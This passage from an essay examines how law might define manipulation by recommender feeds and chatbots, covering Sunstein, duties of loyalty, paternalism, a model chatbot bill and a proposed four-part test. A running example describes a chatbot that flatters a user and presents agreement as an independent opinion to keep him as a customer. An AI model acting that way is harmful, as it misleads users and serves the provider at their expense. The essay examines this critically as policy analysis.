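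How serious the problem is depends on whether "manipulation" is like "cruel", which already condemns whatever it describes, or more like "pressure", which may be justified. Sunstein takes the second view. He thinks a manipulative act can be good, as when someone manipulates their spouse into avoiding a serious health risk, and he wants to define manipulation before judging it. On this view, a wide definition doesn't have to condemn every streak, but we would need a further moral argument to show that a company has done wrong.

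The concept of vulnerability faces a similar danger. According to a post on the blog Transformative Private Law, some scholars have proposed presuming that all consumers are vulnerable online. If a court treated everyone as equally vulnerable, the concept would no longer help it recognise that a lonely teenager needs more protection than a bored adult. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat reply that situational vulnerability should add to existing categories such as age and disability, not replace them, and they accept that some groups are more exposed than others. A court could then hold that any tired user is vulnerable to being kept awake, and still expect more of a company that knows a user is 13.

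A definition can also keep much of its force if it requires self-dealing, because most people would readily criticise someone who profits from another person's weakness at that person's expense. The requirement excludes the nurse who flirts with a patient to get him to take his heart medicine, and many other cases that make a wide definition look silly.

### Who decides what is good for people

Under a rule about people's best interests, somebody else could end up deciding what those interests are. Sunstein argues in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) that manipulation and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, because both replace a person's own choice with that of an outsider, who usually knows less about that person's life. He also suggests that people may have a right to make their own mistakes. On this argument, a regulator who decided what the woman ought to watch would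 be open to the same objection as the manipulation the rule was meant to prevent.

Some of the proposals are open to the charge of paternalism. Richards and Hartzog prefer a best-interests duty to one based on obedience, and they illustrate it with a trustee who refuses to spend an orphaned teenager's money on sports cars, but most users of a video app are adults. Micklitz and colleagues say recommender systems should help people to "live a fuller life and become (better) democratic subjects". Someone who wants to watch funny dog videos has good reason to object to that standard.

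However, these rules mainly limit what a company may do for its own benefit, not what people may watch. The woman could still search for videos about fasting, follow people who make them and distrust her doctor. Leaving the matter to the company would not give her the choice, because the company has already chosen a formula she never saw.

A duty of loyalty would be less paternalistic if it followed the goals people had stated. If a user sets a limit of an hour a day, the company should respect it. If she asks for more videos about fasting, it should provide them. The company would consider her best interests only where she has given no instruction, and even then it could start from what she wanted before it began influencing her. This is close to one of the four tests of autonomy discussed earlier, whether she would have accepted the process if someone had explained it beforehand.

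It wouldn't remove every difficulty. If the man told his chatbot to take his side, it would have to flatter him to obey. That is acceptable if he knows what he is getting, as the nervous poet does, but not if by March he has forgotten his instruction and mistakes the agreement for an independent opinion. The chatbot could obey him and occasionally remind him that he had asked it to take his side.

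### The case for keeping the word narrow

One can accept that the feed and the chatbot do harm without calling it manipulation. On this view, the word should describe what one person deliberately does to another, and other duties should deal with harmful products. Sunstein's earlier paper, *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, argued that manipulation has so many shades that it is exceptionally difficult to regulate "as such" in a market economy. Posner's comment on that paper, *The law, economics, and psychology of manipulation* (2015), argued that the common law already contains an anti-manipulation principle. If he is right, courts can often protect people without a new general definition.

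The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill published in January 2026, would make chatbot providers liable for any injury their chatbot caused a user, even if they had taken all reasonable care. It treats chatbots as products and doesn't define manipulation. It would also require monthly assessments of the risk of harm. Providers could not use personal data from outside the conversations to shape a chatbot's replies unless the user expressly asked for and consented to it. They also could not profile users' personalities beyond what was necessary to fulfil an express request.

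Strict liability like this would avoid arguments about what the company intended or knew. A family whose child had died could concentrate on whether the chatbot caused the death. The man would gain less, because a court might not count an estrangement as an injury, and he would still have to prove that the chatbot caused it. The bill's limits on outside data would still have let the chatbot use everything he told it about his brother.

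A narrow definition must also specify what makes an act manipulative, and its defenders disagree about that. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes covertness only as a common or salient aspect of manipulation, neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The narrow view is most persuasive about law, since courts and regulators can often act without deciding whether anyone manipulated a user. It is less persuasive about what is wrong, because describing the man's case only as a harmful product leaves out that the chatbot kept him as a customer by giving him something that looked like an honest opinion. A faulty charger may injure him more seriously, but it doesn't keep him as a customer in that way.

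The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because someone who wants to keep the definition of manipulation narrow could still support either the duty of loyalty or the rule against exploiting asymmetry. Neither needs a definition of manipulation, and both scored better than most of the rules that define it.

### What the best proposals have in common

The duty of loyalty, the rule on asymmetry and vulnerability, and Uuk's marks differ in form but use much the same criteria, namely an imbalance in knowledge, control or vulnerability, and influence that serves the influencer at the other person's expense. None requires proof that anyone intended the final harm, but they provide no way to recognise influence that builds up gradually.

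One can fill that gap by comparing designs over time. The following synthesis is new, and none of the authors discussed here proposes it. A design manipulates people if a comparison with a feasible alternative shows that:

- over time, it changes what some of them believe, want or do, without helping them to judge whether they have good reason to change
- they could not easily notice this influence or, if they noticed it, resist it
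- it benefits the provider at the expense of goals that these people already had
- the provider knows this, or has deliberately avoided finding out, and keeps the design anyway

The last condition goes beyond what the three proposals share. It comes from the earlier argument that knowledge or wilful blindness can replace an intention to mislead, and it excludes a teacher who honestly passes on a mistaken idea. The condition about existing goals excludes the novelist, because her readers bought a thriller to feel suspense. The friend is excluded too, having nothing to gain by agreeing. The streak becomes manipulative only when it starts to interfere with learning Spanish and the company can see this in its own data.

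On the assumptions used for the table, the feed meets all four conditions. The chatbot meets them if its maker also knows that people like the man come for an independent opinion and leave with a more one-sided view than a less agreeable version would have given them. A company that had never suspected such an effect would not be manipulating anyone, even if its design did just as much damage. Its users would have to rely on negligence law or strict liability.
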